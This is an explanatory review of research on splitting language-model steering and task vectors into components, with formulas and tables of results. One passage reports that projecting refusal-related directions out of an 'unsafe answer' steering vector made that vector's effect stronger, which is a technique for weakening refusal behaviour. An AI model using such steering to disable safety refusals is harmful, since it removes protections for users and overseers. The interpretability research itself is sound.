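$$d_{\text{rec}} = \sum_j w_j, \qquad d_{\text{learn}}(y) = w_y - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq y} w_j$$

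Moving along $d_{\text{rec}}$ should raise all the labels together, and moving along $d_{\text{learn}}(y)$ should raise the right label relative to the others.

To get the task vector, they took the final token's activation in a prompt with an instruction or worked examples, subtracted its activation for the query alone, and averaged over 256 queries. They projected this vector onto $d_{\text{rec}}$. For tasks with three or more labels, they also projected each query's activation difference onto the direction for its correct label and averaged the results. With two labels, they fitted both directions at once. The residual is the rest of the task vector.

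At every layer except the last, they used a metric based on label probabilities. For any vector $x$, it amounts to

$$x^\top G x = \operatorname{Var}_p(w_1 \cdot x, \dots, w_K \cdot x) + \varepsilon \|x\|^2$$

Here $p$ is the set of label probabilities from applying the output vectors directly to the task vector, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. A direction is long under this metric if it raises one label relative to another, so a direction that raises all labels equally has almost no length. $d_{\text{rec}}$ should be such a direction, so how much of a vector counts as task recognition may depend on small differences between the labels and on the choice of $\varepsilon$.

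The researchers then varied the strength of the two components and left the residual alone:

$$u = \alpha v_{\text{rec}} + \beta v_{\text{learn}} + v_{\text{residual}}$$

Setting both coefficients to 1 gives the original vector. They searched values between 0 and 2 in 42 trials per layer, using Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new pair based on earlier results. They also rescaled every candidate vector to the length of the activation at that point, so that longer vectors had no advantage.

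They ran the search on two Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and three Qwen 3.5 models with 2 to 9 billion. The datasets cover the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), whether sentences are subjective or objective (SUBJ), the sentiment of financial news (Financial PhraseBank) and news topics (AG News). Most of the gains came in the middle and later layers. For the Llama models, they also tested the selected settings on 500 new examples per task. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent with the original vector, then with the optimised one.

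| Dataset | 1B, from instructions | 1B, from examples | 8B, from instructions | 8B, from examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 11.2, 79.6 | 80.4, 82.8 | 0.4, 84.2 | 69.8, 85.0 |
| SUBJ | 48.8, 67.8 | 48.8, 67.8 | 55.2, 61.6 | 58.4, 64.4 |
| Financial PhraseBank | 13.0, 56.8 | 60.4, 63.4 | 45.2, 63.0 | 61.0, 62.8 |
| AG News | 0.0, 50.6 | 59.0, 63.2 | 14.8, 65.8 | 57.6, 67.6 |

Accuracy rose in all 16 cases, by an average of 43 points for vectors from instructions and 8 points for vectors from examples. Weak baselines explain some of the largest gains. Horiba and colleagues tested the original vector at the layer where the optimised one did best, which may not be the original's best layer. Several original vectors also scored far below chance. Guessing among the four AG News labels would give about 25% accuracy, so a score of 0% suggests the model wasn't answering with a label. Strengthening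 task recognition would fix this. In the two searches Horiba and colleagues plotted, the best settings did combine a large recognition coefficient with a small learning one.

The learning component adds the same vector for every query, so it can't by itself indicate which label is right for a particular one. The directions for the $K$ labels also sum to zero, so when the labels are equally common, averaging the directions cancels much of what they contain. The choice between labels must therefore depend mostly on the query's own activation.

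When the researchers added each component alone on the two-label tasks, the recognition component changed the model's preference for labels over other words but hardly affected its choice between labels. The learning component changed both, so only the recognition component was specific. Some of this follows from how the researchers built the directions, because adding the labels' output vectors near the end of the network is bound to change the labels' logits.

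As a control, they split the same task vectors along random directions and ran the same search, which also improved accuracy. The recognition and learning directions gave clearly larger gains than random ones for vectors from instructions, but the difference was smaller for vectors from examples. These two directions are useful places to search, but because random directions also help, a gain from adjusting a component is not evidence that the model builds its task vectors from that component. The gains from random directions are surprising because, in a stream with 2,048 dimensions, as in the smaller Llama model, a random direction typically carries about 2% of a vector's length. Doubling or removing that part barely changes the vector, so some of the improvement may come from picking the best of 42 trials.

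This method divides one task by function rather than finding what two tasks share. Classifying film reviews and classifying news both require task recognition, but their labels differ, so their recognition directions differ too. The method also needs a short list of possible answers, which capitalising and translating don't have.

### Finding several directions in one vector

A researcher who doesn't know which directions to expect can try to learn them from data, for example with a sparse autoencoder. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) explain why an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations is misleading when applied to steering vectors. They gave one a steering vector from Gemma 2 2B, then a vector of zeros. The same feature was most active for both, at 95 for the steering vector and 89 for the zeros, so the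 result mostly reflected the autoencoder's own constants. Such an autoencoder also can't represent negative amounts of a feature, which the difference between two activations often contains.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* describes a method called Steering Vector Dissection, which trains a small autoencoder on the differences between activations from two sets of text, such as answers about medicine and answers to general questions. The method pairs each medical activation with the most similar general one and subtracts. The autoencoder learns to rebuild each difference from 16 directions, using about four at a time. To interpret a direction, the researchers add it to the model's activations while the model answers ordinary questions, and another language model describes how the answers change. They discard directions that are irrelevant, redundant or poorly described.

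In Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the remaining directions for medical text included cell signalling, treatment, research studies and disease. To measure their consistency, the researchers steered answers to 128 new instructions, had a language model name the main concept each answer gained, and averaged the similarity between these concepts. For medical text, the ordinary mean-difference vector scored 0.143 to 0.205, depending on the model and layer, while the separated directions averaged 0.329 to 0.455. Across both datasets, the separated directions scored higher in seven of eight settings. Part of this advantage comes from discarding weak candidates, because the same filter also helped when applied to randomly chosen differences.

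The other dataset contrasted unsafe answers with safe ones. Its mean vector included directions associated with refusing requests, which counteracted the rest of the vector. Projecting out one of these directions made the vector's overall effect much stronger in one of four settings and slightly stronger in two, with no detectable change in the fourth. At least some of the directions therefore affect behaviour as well as describing patterns in the data.

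Singular value decomposition, a standard technique for finding the directions that account for most of a set of vectors, produced directions that stood for different concepts, yet it scored higher on consistency in five of the eight settings. A consistent effect therefore does not show that a split is the one the model uses. The researchers say that their split is not unique, since it depends on the training data, the autoencoder's starting values and the number of directions.

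*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that a mean vector steers more reliably when the activation differences from individual examples point in much the same direction as the mean. Splitting the vector may be unnecessary in that case.

### Prompt format inside a task vector

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) measured how much prompt format affects a task vector. They gave four Llama and Qwen models examples of seven relations, including antonyms, translations and plurals. Each relation appeared as open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions.

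They chose attention heads by two criteria. The first was a head's causal effect, as in Todd and colleagues' function vectors. The second was whether a head's outputs were more similar for prompts with the same relation than for prompts with different relations, whatever the format. They summed the outputs of the heads that scored best on the second criterion and called the result a concept vector.

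The two criteria mostly selected different heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two top-20 lists shared one head and the two top-100 lists shared 28. About 10 heads would appear on both top-100 lists by chance, so the two groups are somewhat related.

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of prompt had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even when the relations differed. Vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice ones.

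To test how this affects steering, Opiełka and colleagues wrote prompts that mixed examples of one relation with examples of translation into French. When the new word was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B favoured the beginning of the French translation. The table shows the next token that each antonym vector promoted most and the rise in its probability, in percentage points.

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
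|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", 56 | "sweet", 49 |
| Open-ended, French | "su", 31 | "sweet", 54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, 53 | "sweet", 35 |

The token "su" begins "sucré", French for "sweet", and an opening bracket precedes each option in the multiple-choice prompts. Researchers extract a function vector just before the model answers, so the vector can include the language and layout of the answer as well as the relation. The language part seems fairly general, because vectors from Spanish prompts promoted French translations almost as much as vectors from French prompts did.

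The large part that two function vectors share may therefore be mostly format, so the mean of the capitalising and repeating vectors could represent the layout of their prompts more than any shared ability to copy. Subtracting one vector from the other would remove both the format and the copying. To separate copying from format, a researcher would need to extract both vectors in several formats and look for the shared part that persists across them.

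Concept vectors had almost no effect on prompts without examples, so they are not simply the task with the format removed. They also steered less strongly than function vectors when the formats matched. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the heads behind concept vectors may detect the task that the other heads carry out. These heads may instead be a backup that the model doesn't normally need.

### Conceptors

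A task vector records the average of a set of activations but not how they vary around it. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, replaced the vector with a conceptor, a matrix that retains some of this information. If the rows of $X$ are $n$ activations from prompts that demonstrate a task, the conceptor is

$$C = R\,(R + \alpha^{-2} I)^{-1}, \qquad R = \frac{X^\top X}{n}$$

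To steer the model, they multiply the residual stream by this matrix and a strength $\beta$:

$$h \leftarrow \beta C h$$

Projecting a vector onto a set of directions keeps the part of the vector that lies along them and removes the rest. A conceptor is a soft projection, which scales each direction by a number between 0 and 1. If the average squared activation along one of the principal directions of $R$ is $\lambda$, the conceptor multiplies that direction by $\lambda / (\lambda + \alpha^{-2})$. The constant $\alpha$ is called the aperture, and a larger aperture moves these multipliers closer to 1.

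Conceptors also have logical operations:

$$\text{NOT } C = I - C$$

$$C_1 \text{ AND } C_2 = (C_1^{-1} + C_2^{-1} - I)^{-1}$$

$$C_1 \text{ OR } C_2 = \text{NOT}\,(\text{NOT } C_1 \text{ AND NOT } C_2)$$

Suppose that activations have only two directions, one for copying and one for a change of case, and that the aperture is 1. If the average squared activations are 9 and 1 for capitalising, and 9 and 0.25 for repeating, the conceptors scale the two directions as follows:

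| Conceptor | Copying | Change of case |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalise | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Repeat | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Capitalise AND repeat | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Capitalise OR repeat | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| NOT repeat | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Capitalise AND NOT repeat | 0.10 | 0.44 |

These operations are soft versions of intersecting, uniting and subtracting neuron sets. AND keeps most of the copying that the two tasks share, while "capitalise AND NOT repeat" keeps mostly the change of case. But a conceptor measures only how large activations are along a direction, not whether the model uses that direction for the task.

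Postmus and Abreu tested conceptors on GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. They used the tasks from Todd and colleagues' work on function vectors and gave no examples in the prompts. These are the accuracies in GPT-J with the best layer and settings for each method. Centring subtracts the average activation on ordinary text from the vector.

| Task | Added vector | Centred vector | Conceptor |
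|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 20.5% | 31.2% | 52.1% |
| Capitalise | 93.2% | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| Country to capital | 32.0% | 63.9% | 81.6% |
| English to French | 18.9% | 34.3% | 59.0% |
| Present to past tense | 69.7% | 83.3% | 91.6% |

Conceptors did best on every task in both models, but the baselines were fairly weak. The added vectors were averages of the residual stream, not function vectors. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues' function vectors did about as well as conceptors on antonyms and capitals, though the test words were different.

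Postmus and Abreu also combined the conceptors for two tasks with AND and tested the result on composite tasks, including one that combined antonyms with translation into French. In GPT-J, the combined conceptor outperformed the average of the two task vectors. This is surprising because a composite task needs the specific parts of both tasks, and in the toy example AND suppresses whatever is specific to one. OR seems the more natural choice. The activations for real tasks evidently don't divide as neatly as the toy ones. The experiments used neither NOT nor OR on its own, so they don't test whether conceptors can isolate a task-specific part.

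### Different vectors with the same effect

There is a more general objection to all these splits. If many different vectors steer a model equally well, splitting one of them may reveal more about how the researcher extracted it than about the model. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a version of this for small interventions. Let $J$ be the matrix of gradients that converts a small change in an activation into a change in the logits. If some vector $v_0$ has no effect on the logits, so that $J v_0 = 0$, then

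$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and $v$ and $v + v_0$ steer identically. The same applies to the parts of a vector. If $v = s + u$, then $s + v_0$ and $u - v_0$ also add up to $v$, and each has the same effect as the part it replaces. Steering can't determine which split is right.

The proof's scope is limited because $J$ differs from prompt to prompt. A vector that has no effect on one prompt may affect another, so fewer vectors are equivalent across all prompts than on any single prompt.

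Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested steering vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness, in a Llama and a Qwen model. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the traits by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. They counted changes below 0.2 as negligible, but one trait changed by an average of 0.29 in a further test with 50 random directions. The added vectors had a length of 1, so they would barely change a much longer steering vector.

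They then compared mean-difference vectors with vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation. The cosine similarity between the two kinds of vector ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. This is better evidence if both vectors change the model's behaviour substantially, since two vectors that do nothing will also have similar effects.

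*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) likewise notes, citing work by Jacob and Turner, that even orthogonal vectors can produce the same behaviour. Conversely, *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports vectors in Qwen 3.5 9B with cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64 that had no effect on behaviour. Similarity between two vectors is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a shared effect.

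Different vectors may still act through the same computation. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) compared vectors from three extraction methods in a case study of one behaviour. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the circuit that carried the effect of one also accounted for most of the effect of the others. Random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect. The circuit may therefore be a better place than the vector to look for what two tasks share.

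We can also choose a metric that ignores the ambiguous part. With $G = J^\top J$, the length of a vector is the size of its effect on the logits, so $v_0$ has zero length, and $v$ and $v + v_0$ count as the same vector. Horiba and colleagues' metric is a rough version of this that uses only the labels and skips the later layers. The drawback is that the split then leaves out anything in the activation that doesn't affect the output on the prompts used to compute $J$.

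Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) report in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* that several extraction methods recover the same task vectors when activations are approximately the sum of an overall average, a task vector and a vector for the current token. This approximation held in small transformers trained on synthetic data, such as rolls of biased dice, but failed when the task was a string of brackets scattered among random tokens. They treat it as a property to test, so a researcher can check it before relying on a split.

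Selective steering effects are evidence for a split, even if its directions aren't unique. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) describes separate vectors for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. The researchers steered along each vector and compared the change in its target behaviour with the largest change in either of the other two. Across several models, each vector mainly changed its target behaviour. If one mechanism produced all three behaviours, steering along any vector should have changed all of them.

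## Setting neurons and adding vectors compared

Changing a few neurons and adding a steering vector look like different kinds of intervention. Within one layer they are closely related, because an MLP's output is a sum over its neurons. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$, and $w_i$ is its fixed vector in the down-projection, the MLP adds

$$\sum_i a_i w_i$$

to the residual stream. Suppose a researcher picks a set $S$ of these neurons and changes each activation by $\delta_i$. The stream then changes by

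$$\Delta h = \sum_{i \in S} \delta_i w_i$$

and every later layer receives exactly what it would have received if the researcher had added $\Delta h$ as a steering vector at that point. (Some models rescale the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, and then $\Delta h$ also depends on the rescaling.)

### Shifting, setting and scaling

A researcher can shift an activation by a fixed amount, set it to a fixed value or multiply it by a factor. Only a shift adds the same vector on every prompt.

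| Change to each neuron | Vector added to the stream | Same on every prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Shift it by $\delta_i$ | $\sum_{i \in S} \delta_i w_i$ | Yes |
| Set it to $c_i$ | $\sum_{i \in S} (c_i - a_i)\, w_i$ | No |
| Multiply it by $k_i$ | $\sum_{i \in S} (k_i - 1)\, a_i w_i$ | No |

Take two neurons with output weights (1, 0) and (1, 1), and set both to 1. On a prompt where they stood at 0.2 and 0.5, this adds

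$$0.8\,(1,0) + 0.5\,(1,1) = (1.3,\ 0.5)$$

On a prompt where both neurons were already at 1, setting them to 1 adds nothing. If they were at 2 and 0, it adds (0, 1). In all three cases, the two neurons end up contributing (2, 1) to the stream.

Adding (1.3, 0.5) as a steering vector has the same effect only on the first prompt. On the second, where the neurons already contribute (2, 1), it brings the total to (3.3, 1.5). A constant vector can therefore overshoot when the model is already doing the task. Setting the neurons to fixed values avoids this but erases whatever they encoded about the prompt. This is equivalent to ablating them to zero and then adding the constant vector $\sum c_i w_i$.

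If a neuron's activation encodes which word the model has to capitalise, setting it to a fixed value makes it identical for "house" and "river", and later layers can no longer use it to tell the words apart. Adding a vector shifts the activation by the same amount for both words, which preserves the difference. A researcher searching for shared components who sets the neurons of a copying mechanism to their average values may therefore break the copying they hoped to activate.

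### One vector, many neuron sets

Each MLP in Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, but the residual stream has only 4,096 coordinates. Unless the output weights are unusually redundant, shifting neurons in one layer can reproduce any steering vector added after that layer, in infinitely many ways. A small set of neurons can produce a much narrower range of vectors, since the output weights of ten neurons in one layer span at most ten dimensions.

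Neuron overlap and vector similarity can therefore give opposite results. If we add a third neuron with output weights (2, 1) to the example, raising it by 1 adds (2, 1) to the stream, and so does raising the first two by 1 each. These two interventions have no neurons in common, so their Jaccard index is 0, yet their vectors are identical. Lowering the first two neurons by 1 each adds (−2, −1), the opposite of the vector from raising them, although both interventions use the same neurons. Two tasks with very few neurons in common could still affect later layers in the same way.

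### Changes in several layers

When the neurons in a set belong to different layers, changing the earlier ones also changes the activations of the later ones through the residual stream. The effect of the earlier change still passes through a later neuron if the researcher shifts that neuron's activation, but not if the researcher sets it to a fixed value.

Ernst and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a small network that computes $x^2$ by multiplying two copies of $x$. One intervention adds $\delta_1$ to $x$ before the network copies it, and another adds $\delta_2$ to one of the copies. Together they change the output by

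$$(x + \delta_1 + \delta_2)(x + \delta_1) - x^2 = \underbrace{2x\delta_1 + \delta_1^2}_{\text{first alone}} + \underbrace{x\delta_2}_{\text{second alone}} + \delta_1\delta_2$$

With $x = 3$ and both shifts equal to 1, the first intervention alone raises the output by 7 and the second by 3, but together they raise it by 11, which is 1 more than the sum of their separate effects. Attention and gated MLPs also multiply activations, so this kind of interaction can arise in many places in a transformer. Even when the shifts are constant, if they are spread over several layers, generally no single steering vector can reproduce their effect on every prompt.

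### How Distributed Sparse Interventions chooses what to change

Ernst and colleagues designed a method, Distributed Sparse Interventions (DSI), around these interactions. It changes individual coordinates of the attention heads' outputs before the attention block projects them back to the width of the stream. Ernst and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, but "head coordinates" is clearer. The algebra is the same, since each head coordinate also multiplies a fixed vector and adds the result to the stream. DSI shifts the coordinates rather than setting them, so in each layer it adds a constant vector at the final token.

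The researchers tested whether a simple ranking would be enough by taking the 16 head coordinates in Llama 3.2 3B with the highest scores for translating English into French. They shifted coordinates sampled from this group one at a time and in pairs from different layers. Shifting some of them lowered the logit of the correct French word, although all 16 should have raised it according to their scores. The logit also did not change in proportion to the size of the shift. For pairs, shifting the two coordinates by different multiples of their usual change worked best.

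DSI therefore fits a strength for each coordinate. It uses 100 prompts that each contain ten worked examples of the task and 100 prompts with none. The difference between a coordinate's average activation in the two groups, $a'_i$, is how much it naturally changes when the model does the task. DSI multiplies this by the average gradient of the right answer's logit with respect to the coordinate, computed on the prompts without examples, and keeps the $n$ coordinates with the largest products. The gradient is similar to the one in RelP and uses the same halving at multiplications. It does not treat attention weights as constants, so a coordinate can score highly by changing where a later head attends.

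An optimiser then adjusts the shifts:

$$\delta_i = s_i\, a'_i, \qquad \text{at most } n \text{ of the } s_i \text{ different from zero}$$

All the chosen coordinates start with $s_i = 1$. At each step the optimiser recomputes the gradients at the current shifts, so the estimate includes interactions such as $\delta_1\delta_2$. It can change the strengths and swap coordinates in and out of the set. It takes up to 50 steps and restarts ten times from slightly different values. The objective is the probability of the right answer rather than its logit, because a shift that raises every logit would otherwise look successful.

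### DSI's accuracy with 64 coordinates or fewer

The researchers tested DSI on 12 of the tasks from Todd and colleagues' work on function vectors, using the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 3 8B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. The answer appears in the prompt for six tasks, such as picking the fruit from three words, but not for the other six, such as naming a country's capital. The test prompts contain no worked examples, and only the first token of the answer is scored. This table averages the results over all tasks and models.

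| Head coordinates shifted | Full method | Without refinement | With an ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 79% | 44% | 44% |
| 32 | 83% | 56% | 55% |
| 64 | 86% | 66% | 63% |

The models have between 69,632 and 147,456 head coordinates, so a set of 64 is less than 0.1% of the total in each. Refinement makes the largest difference when the set is smallest, as one would expect if a few badly chosen coordinates matter more in a set of 16 than in a set of 64. It substantially changed which coordinates were in the set, as well as the strengths. The total size of the shifts across the set wasn't consistently larger or smaller with refinement, so the gain doesn't come simply from larger shifts.

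Adding coordinates to a set sometimes lowered its accuracy. This happened for capitals and French translation in Qwen 3, and in Llama 3.2 the French set's accuracy fell from 80% with 16 coordinates to 64% with 32. The optimiser could have reproduced the smaller set by leaving the extra coordinates at zero, so it must have found either a worse solution or one that fitted the training words but did not generalise.

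Ernst and colleagues report that DSI outperforms function vectors on these tasks and often does as well as giving the model ten worked examples. But the methods differ in three ways at once, because DSI spreads its changes over many layers, changes few coordinates, and fits the strength of each change to the right answers. A standard function vector is an average whose individual coordinates are not fitted. The result therefore shows that a small, fitted set of shifts can beat an unfitted dense vector, but not that neurons are a better unit than directions.

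Another of their comparisons comes closer to separating these factors. With few coordinates, sets spread across layers clearly outperformed sets confined to one layer. Todd and colleagues had found that leaving each head's output at its own layer made little difference on most tasks, but their vectors included every coordinate of the chosen heads. Spreading an intervention across layers may matter mainly when it uses few coordinates.

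On AxBench, a benchmark that tests steering towards several hundred concepts in open-ended text, DSI only matched recent steering methods and needed larger sets to do so. Its sets for related concepts were similar, which suggests that concepts, like tasks, share head coordinates.

Wang and colleagues have similar evidence that neurons need individual strengths. In the vision-language models described earlier, they multiplied each neuron in a task's most important group by its own learned factor. This worked better than multiplying the whole group by the best single factor found in a search, and better than changing random neurons. The same factors also improved performance on new datasets without further training. As with DSI, the better method had many more adjustable numbers than the single-factor method.

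### Splitting copying from changing tense and translating

The first version of Ernst and colleagues' paper (July 2026) also contains the most direct attempt to split a task's set into a part for copying and a part for whatever else the task needs. A later version leaves this experiment out. Ernst and colleagues had noticed that the shifts for the past-tense task made Qwen 3 repeat itself in ordinary conversation. They suspected that changing a verb's tense and translating a word both consist of copying the word and transforming the copy.

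To test this, they built a copying task from the English words in the translation task, with each word as its own answer, and ran DSI on it with a set of 2,048 head coordinates. They then split the much smaller set for each of the other two tasks into coordinates that were also in the copying set and those that were not. Using a large copying set makes it less likely that a shared coordinate is missed because it ranked just below the cut-off.

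In Qwen 3, 23 of the 32 coordinates for the past tense were also in the copying set, as were 11 of the 16 for French in Llama 3.2. Random sets of these sizes would share less than half a coordinate on average, though more if they clustered in the same heads. The researchers shifted the shared coordinates and the remaining ones separately, and measured accuracy on the original task and on copying.

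| Coordinates shifted | Qwen 3: past tense | Qwen 3: copying | Llama 3.2: French | Llama 3.2: copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% | 2% | 63% |
| Shared with copying (23 and 11) | 3% | 92% | 1% | 92% |
| The rest (9 and 5) | 37% | 27% | 25% | 44% |
| The task's whole set (32 and 16) | 85% | 65% | 80% | 3% |

On single words, the shared part was enough to produce copying. Across the three set sizes the researchers tried for each task, it scored 90% to 96% on copying and at most 3% on the original task.

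The remainders did much worse. For the past tense, the part outside the copying set reached 1%, 37% and 52% with sets of 16, 32 and 64 coordinates. With the 16-coordinate set, this part mostly made Qwen 3 copy the word, raising copying from 20% to 55%. For French, the remainders reached 14% to 25%. Ernst and colleagues acknowledge that the parts they derive don't always produce the behaviour associated with them.

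In an AND circuit, the task-specific part should work only when copying is already active, so a weak remainder doesn't necessarily mean the split failed. The French results fit this well. Shifting the 11 shared coordinates makes Llama copy 92% of words and translate 1%. Shifting the other five as well lowers copying to 3% and raises translation to 80%, although shifting those five alone gives only 25% translation. For the past tense, the parts score 3% and 37% separately and 85% together. Accuracies don't have to add up even when logits do, so these gaps don't measure interference precisely, but an AND circuit would produce them.

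The same numbers could also arise because DSI fits all of a task's shifts together, so each coordinate's strength is right only when the others are present. Removing any five of the 16 might therefore ruin translation, even if those five had nothing to do with French. The missing control is to split the same set at random into groups of 11 and five, then test each group on both tasks. If a random group of 11 also made the model copy, the overlap with the copying set would explain very little.

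It is also unclear how much the shared part has to do with copying itself. DSI derives every shift from the difference between prompts with ten examples and prompts with none, so all its sets may include coordinates that respond to the presence of examples or that encourage short answers in the format of the prompt. A test prompt contains only a word and a place for the answer, and Llama repeats the word on 63% of such prompts without any intervention. If repeating is the model's usual response when the task is unclear, encouraging a short answer could increase copying without activating any copying mechanism. Shifting the same coordinates on prompts for naming capitals or picking the middle word of three would help to distinguish this explanation from one based on a copying mechanism.

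The whole past-tense set's high copying score, 65%, is easier to explain. The copying test uses words from the translation task. If the word is a noun or a verb already in the past tense, repeating it may be the most sensible answer for a model producing past tenses.

Ernst and colleagues also had Qwen 3 answer ten ordinary questions while they applied the shifts at every token. When they shifted the whole past-tense set, the model wrote past-tense sentences that soon repeated endlessly. Shifting only the shared part also caused loops, but usually in the present tense. One answer, for example, was filled with a repeated statement about feeling fine. The text was much more fluent when they shifted only the remaining nine coordinates. For example, when asked whether Annie Ernaux's books are good, the model gave a history of her career full of dates.

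These examples are weaker evidence of a split than the single-word tests. The loops repeat the model's own words more than the user's, and many language models fall into loops when an intervention disturbs them enough. The nine-coordinate set also did more than change verb tenses. When asked about lunch, Qwen 3 wrote that it had eaten between midnight and 6 a.m. on a particular date in 2024. When asked how to make pancakes, it wrote mostly in the present tense but gave the day on which someone had tasted them. "Refer to past events" may describe this part better than "use the past tense". In Llama 3.2, setting the five coordinates for French often left the language of free text unchanged or produced a mixture of French and English.

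Ernst and colleagues did not combine sets from different tasks, so they did not test whether the shifts for the past tense and for French can together produce a French verb in the past tense. They also did not measure interference between tasks or compare their split with subtracting a copying vector from a translation vector. They never ablated the shared coordinates in a prompt with examples, which would have shown whether normal translation depends on them.

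That last comparison would be informative because the two methods have more in common than their names suggest. DSI uses constant shifts, so in every layer the vector added by the whole set is the sum of the vectors added by its two parts:

$$\sum_{i \in S} \delta_i w_i = \sum_{i \in S \cap C} \delta_i w_i + \sum_{i \in S \setminus C} \delta_i w_i$$

Here $C$ is the copying set. Removing the shared coordinates is also a vector subtraction, and what is subtracted depends on which coordinates are in $C$. Ordinary subtraction instead removes the whole copying vector, with the strengths that suit copying. It is still unknown which rule leaves a better remainder.

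### Steering a model into another language

Vectors won a larger comparison, on controlling which language a model answers in. Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaS-Bench*, put 70 questions to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in each of 32 languages and tried to make it answer every question in a chosen target language, using various steering methods. An automatic classifier identified the language of the answer. Another language model, Qwen 3 8B, rated its relevance as 0, 1 or 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the target language, $F$, and the average relevance, $R$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

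$$\text{score} = \frac{2FR}{F+R}$$

A method that always produces German but never answers the question scores zero.

The steering vector was a difference-in-means vector, the model's average activation on text in the target language minus its average on text in the language of the question. The researchers rescaled it to a fixed length and added it at one layer. The neuron method, from Tang and colleagues (2024), selects MLP neurons that are active for few languages. It then either adds each neuron's average activation in the target language to its current activation, which is the shift from the derivation above, or replaces the current activation with that average, which is the fixed value. In both cases, an adjustable multiplier scales the average. The researchers could also set the neurons for other languages to zero.

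| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Difference-in-means vector | 84.5 |
| Language-specific neurons | 80.1 |
| Instruction in English to use the target language | 67.7 |
| Instruction in the target language | 67.3 |
| Vector from a trained classifier | 48.6 |
| Difference in means of sparse autoencoder features | 42.3 |

These are the published averages. Averaging the 32 published scores for individual languages gives 81.9 for the vector and 77.9 for the neurons, so the gap is about four points in both cases.

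Danish, Norwegian and Romanian account for more than half of that gap. In Danish, the vector scored 90.1 and the neurons 53.7. The vector scored higher in 23 languages, the neurons in eight, and they tied in Indonesian, but the median difference was only 1.3 points.

Shared neurons might explain the Danish result. Gurgurov and colleagues found that the neuron sets for different languages overlapped substantially only within language families. A neuron that is active for both Danish and Norwegian pushes the model towards both, and setting the neurons for every other language to zero might remove some that the model needs for Danish. A difference vector is less likely to have this problem, because it also records how much more active each coordinate is in Danish than in the source language. However, the Swedish result counts against this explanation, because setting neurons still scored 89.8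 for Swedish, which is as closely related to Danish and Norwegian as they are to each other.

Gurgurov and colleagues tuned the two methods to a roughly similar degree, using ten million tokens of text per language for each. For the vectors, they varied the layer and tried three strengths. For the neurons, they varied the share changed from 1% to 5%, and tried activating them with and without setting the others to zero. They reported the best configuration of each method. The searches covered different settings, so it's hard to say which method had the better chance of performing well, and a median gap of 1.3 points is too small to be strong evidence that one is better.

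The neuron intervention was also not sparse. Performance rose slightly as the share of changed neurons increased from 1% to 5%, and 5% of this model's MLP neurons is about 23,000. Activating the target language's neurons and setting other languages' neurons to zero worked better than activation alone. The original language's contribution may interfere with the target language, and zeroing removes however much of it is present on a given prompt.

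The best strength for a vector depended on the layer. A strength of 1 was enough in early layers, while a strength of 5 worked best around layer 20. Strong vectors made the answers incoherent when added in early layers but did little harm in late ones. The language-specific neurons are also mostly in the later half of the model, especially in layers 24 to 28. Both methods therefore seem to work best where the model represents the language of its answer separately from the content.

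### Neuron groups from matrix factorisation

The neuron groups in the experiments above come from comparing prompts that a researcher has labelled. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2026), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, find groups without labels, by looking for patterns of neurons that are active together. They collect an MLP's activations on many inputs in a matrix $A$, with a row for each neuron and a column for each input, and approximate it as a product:

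$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature that assigns a weight to every neuron in the layer, with most weights close to zero. Each column of $Y$ gives the amount of every feature in one input. These amounts can't be negative, so the factorisation builds an input's activations only by adding features. But the weights in $Z$ can be negative, so two features can still partly cancel on a neuron.

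Suppose three neurons have activations of (2, 2, 0) when a model repeats a word and (2, 2, 1) when it capitalises one. The factorisation could return the features (2, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Repeating uses only the first feature and capitalising uses both, so the first is shared and the second is specific to capitalising. But the factorisation could also return (2, 2, 0) and (2, 2, 1), with one feature for each task and nothing shared. Both pairs reproduce the activations perfectly. A preference for features with few neurons favours the first pair, and more tasks would make the second approach less economical because it needs a separate feature for each one.

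A feature corresponds to a direction in the residual stream by the same sum as before. Shafran and colleagues multiply its neuron weights by the MLP's output weights:

$$f = \sum_i z_i w_i$$

If the three neurons have output weights of (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), the first feature becomes the vector (4, 2) and the second becomes (0, 2). A researcher can therefore treat the same feature as a group of neurons or as a steering vector. The advantage of doing arithmetic on features is that the researcher knows which neurons contribute to each direction.

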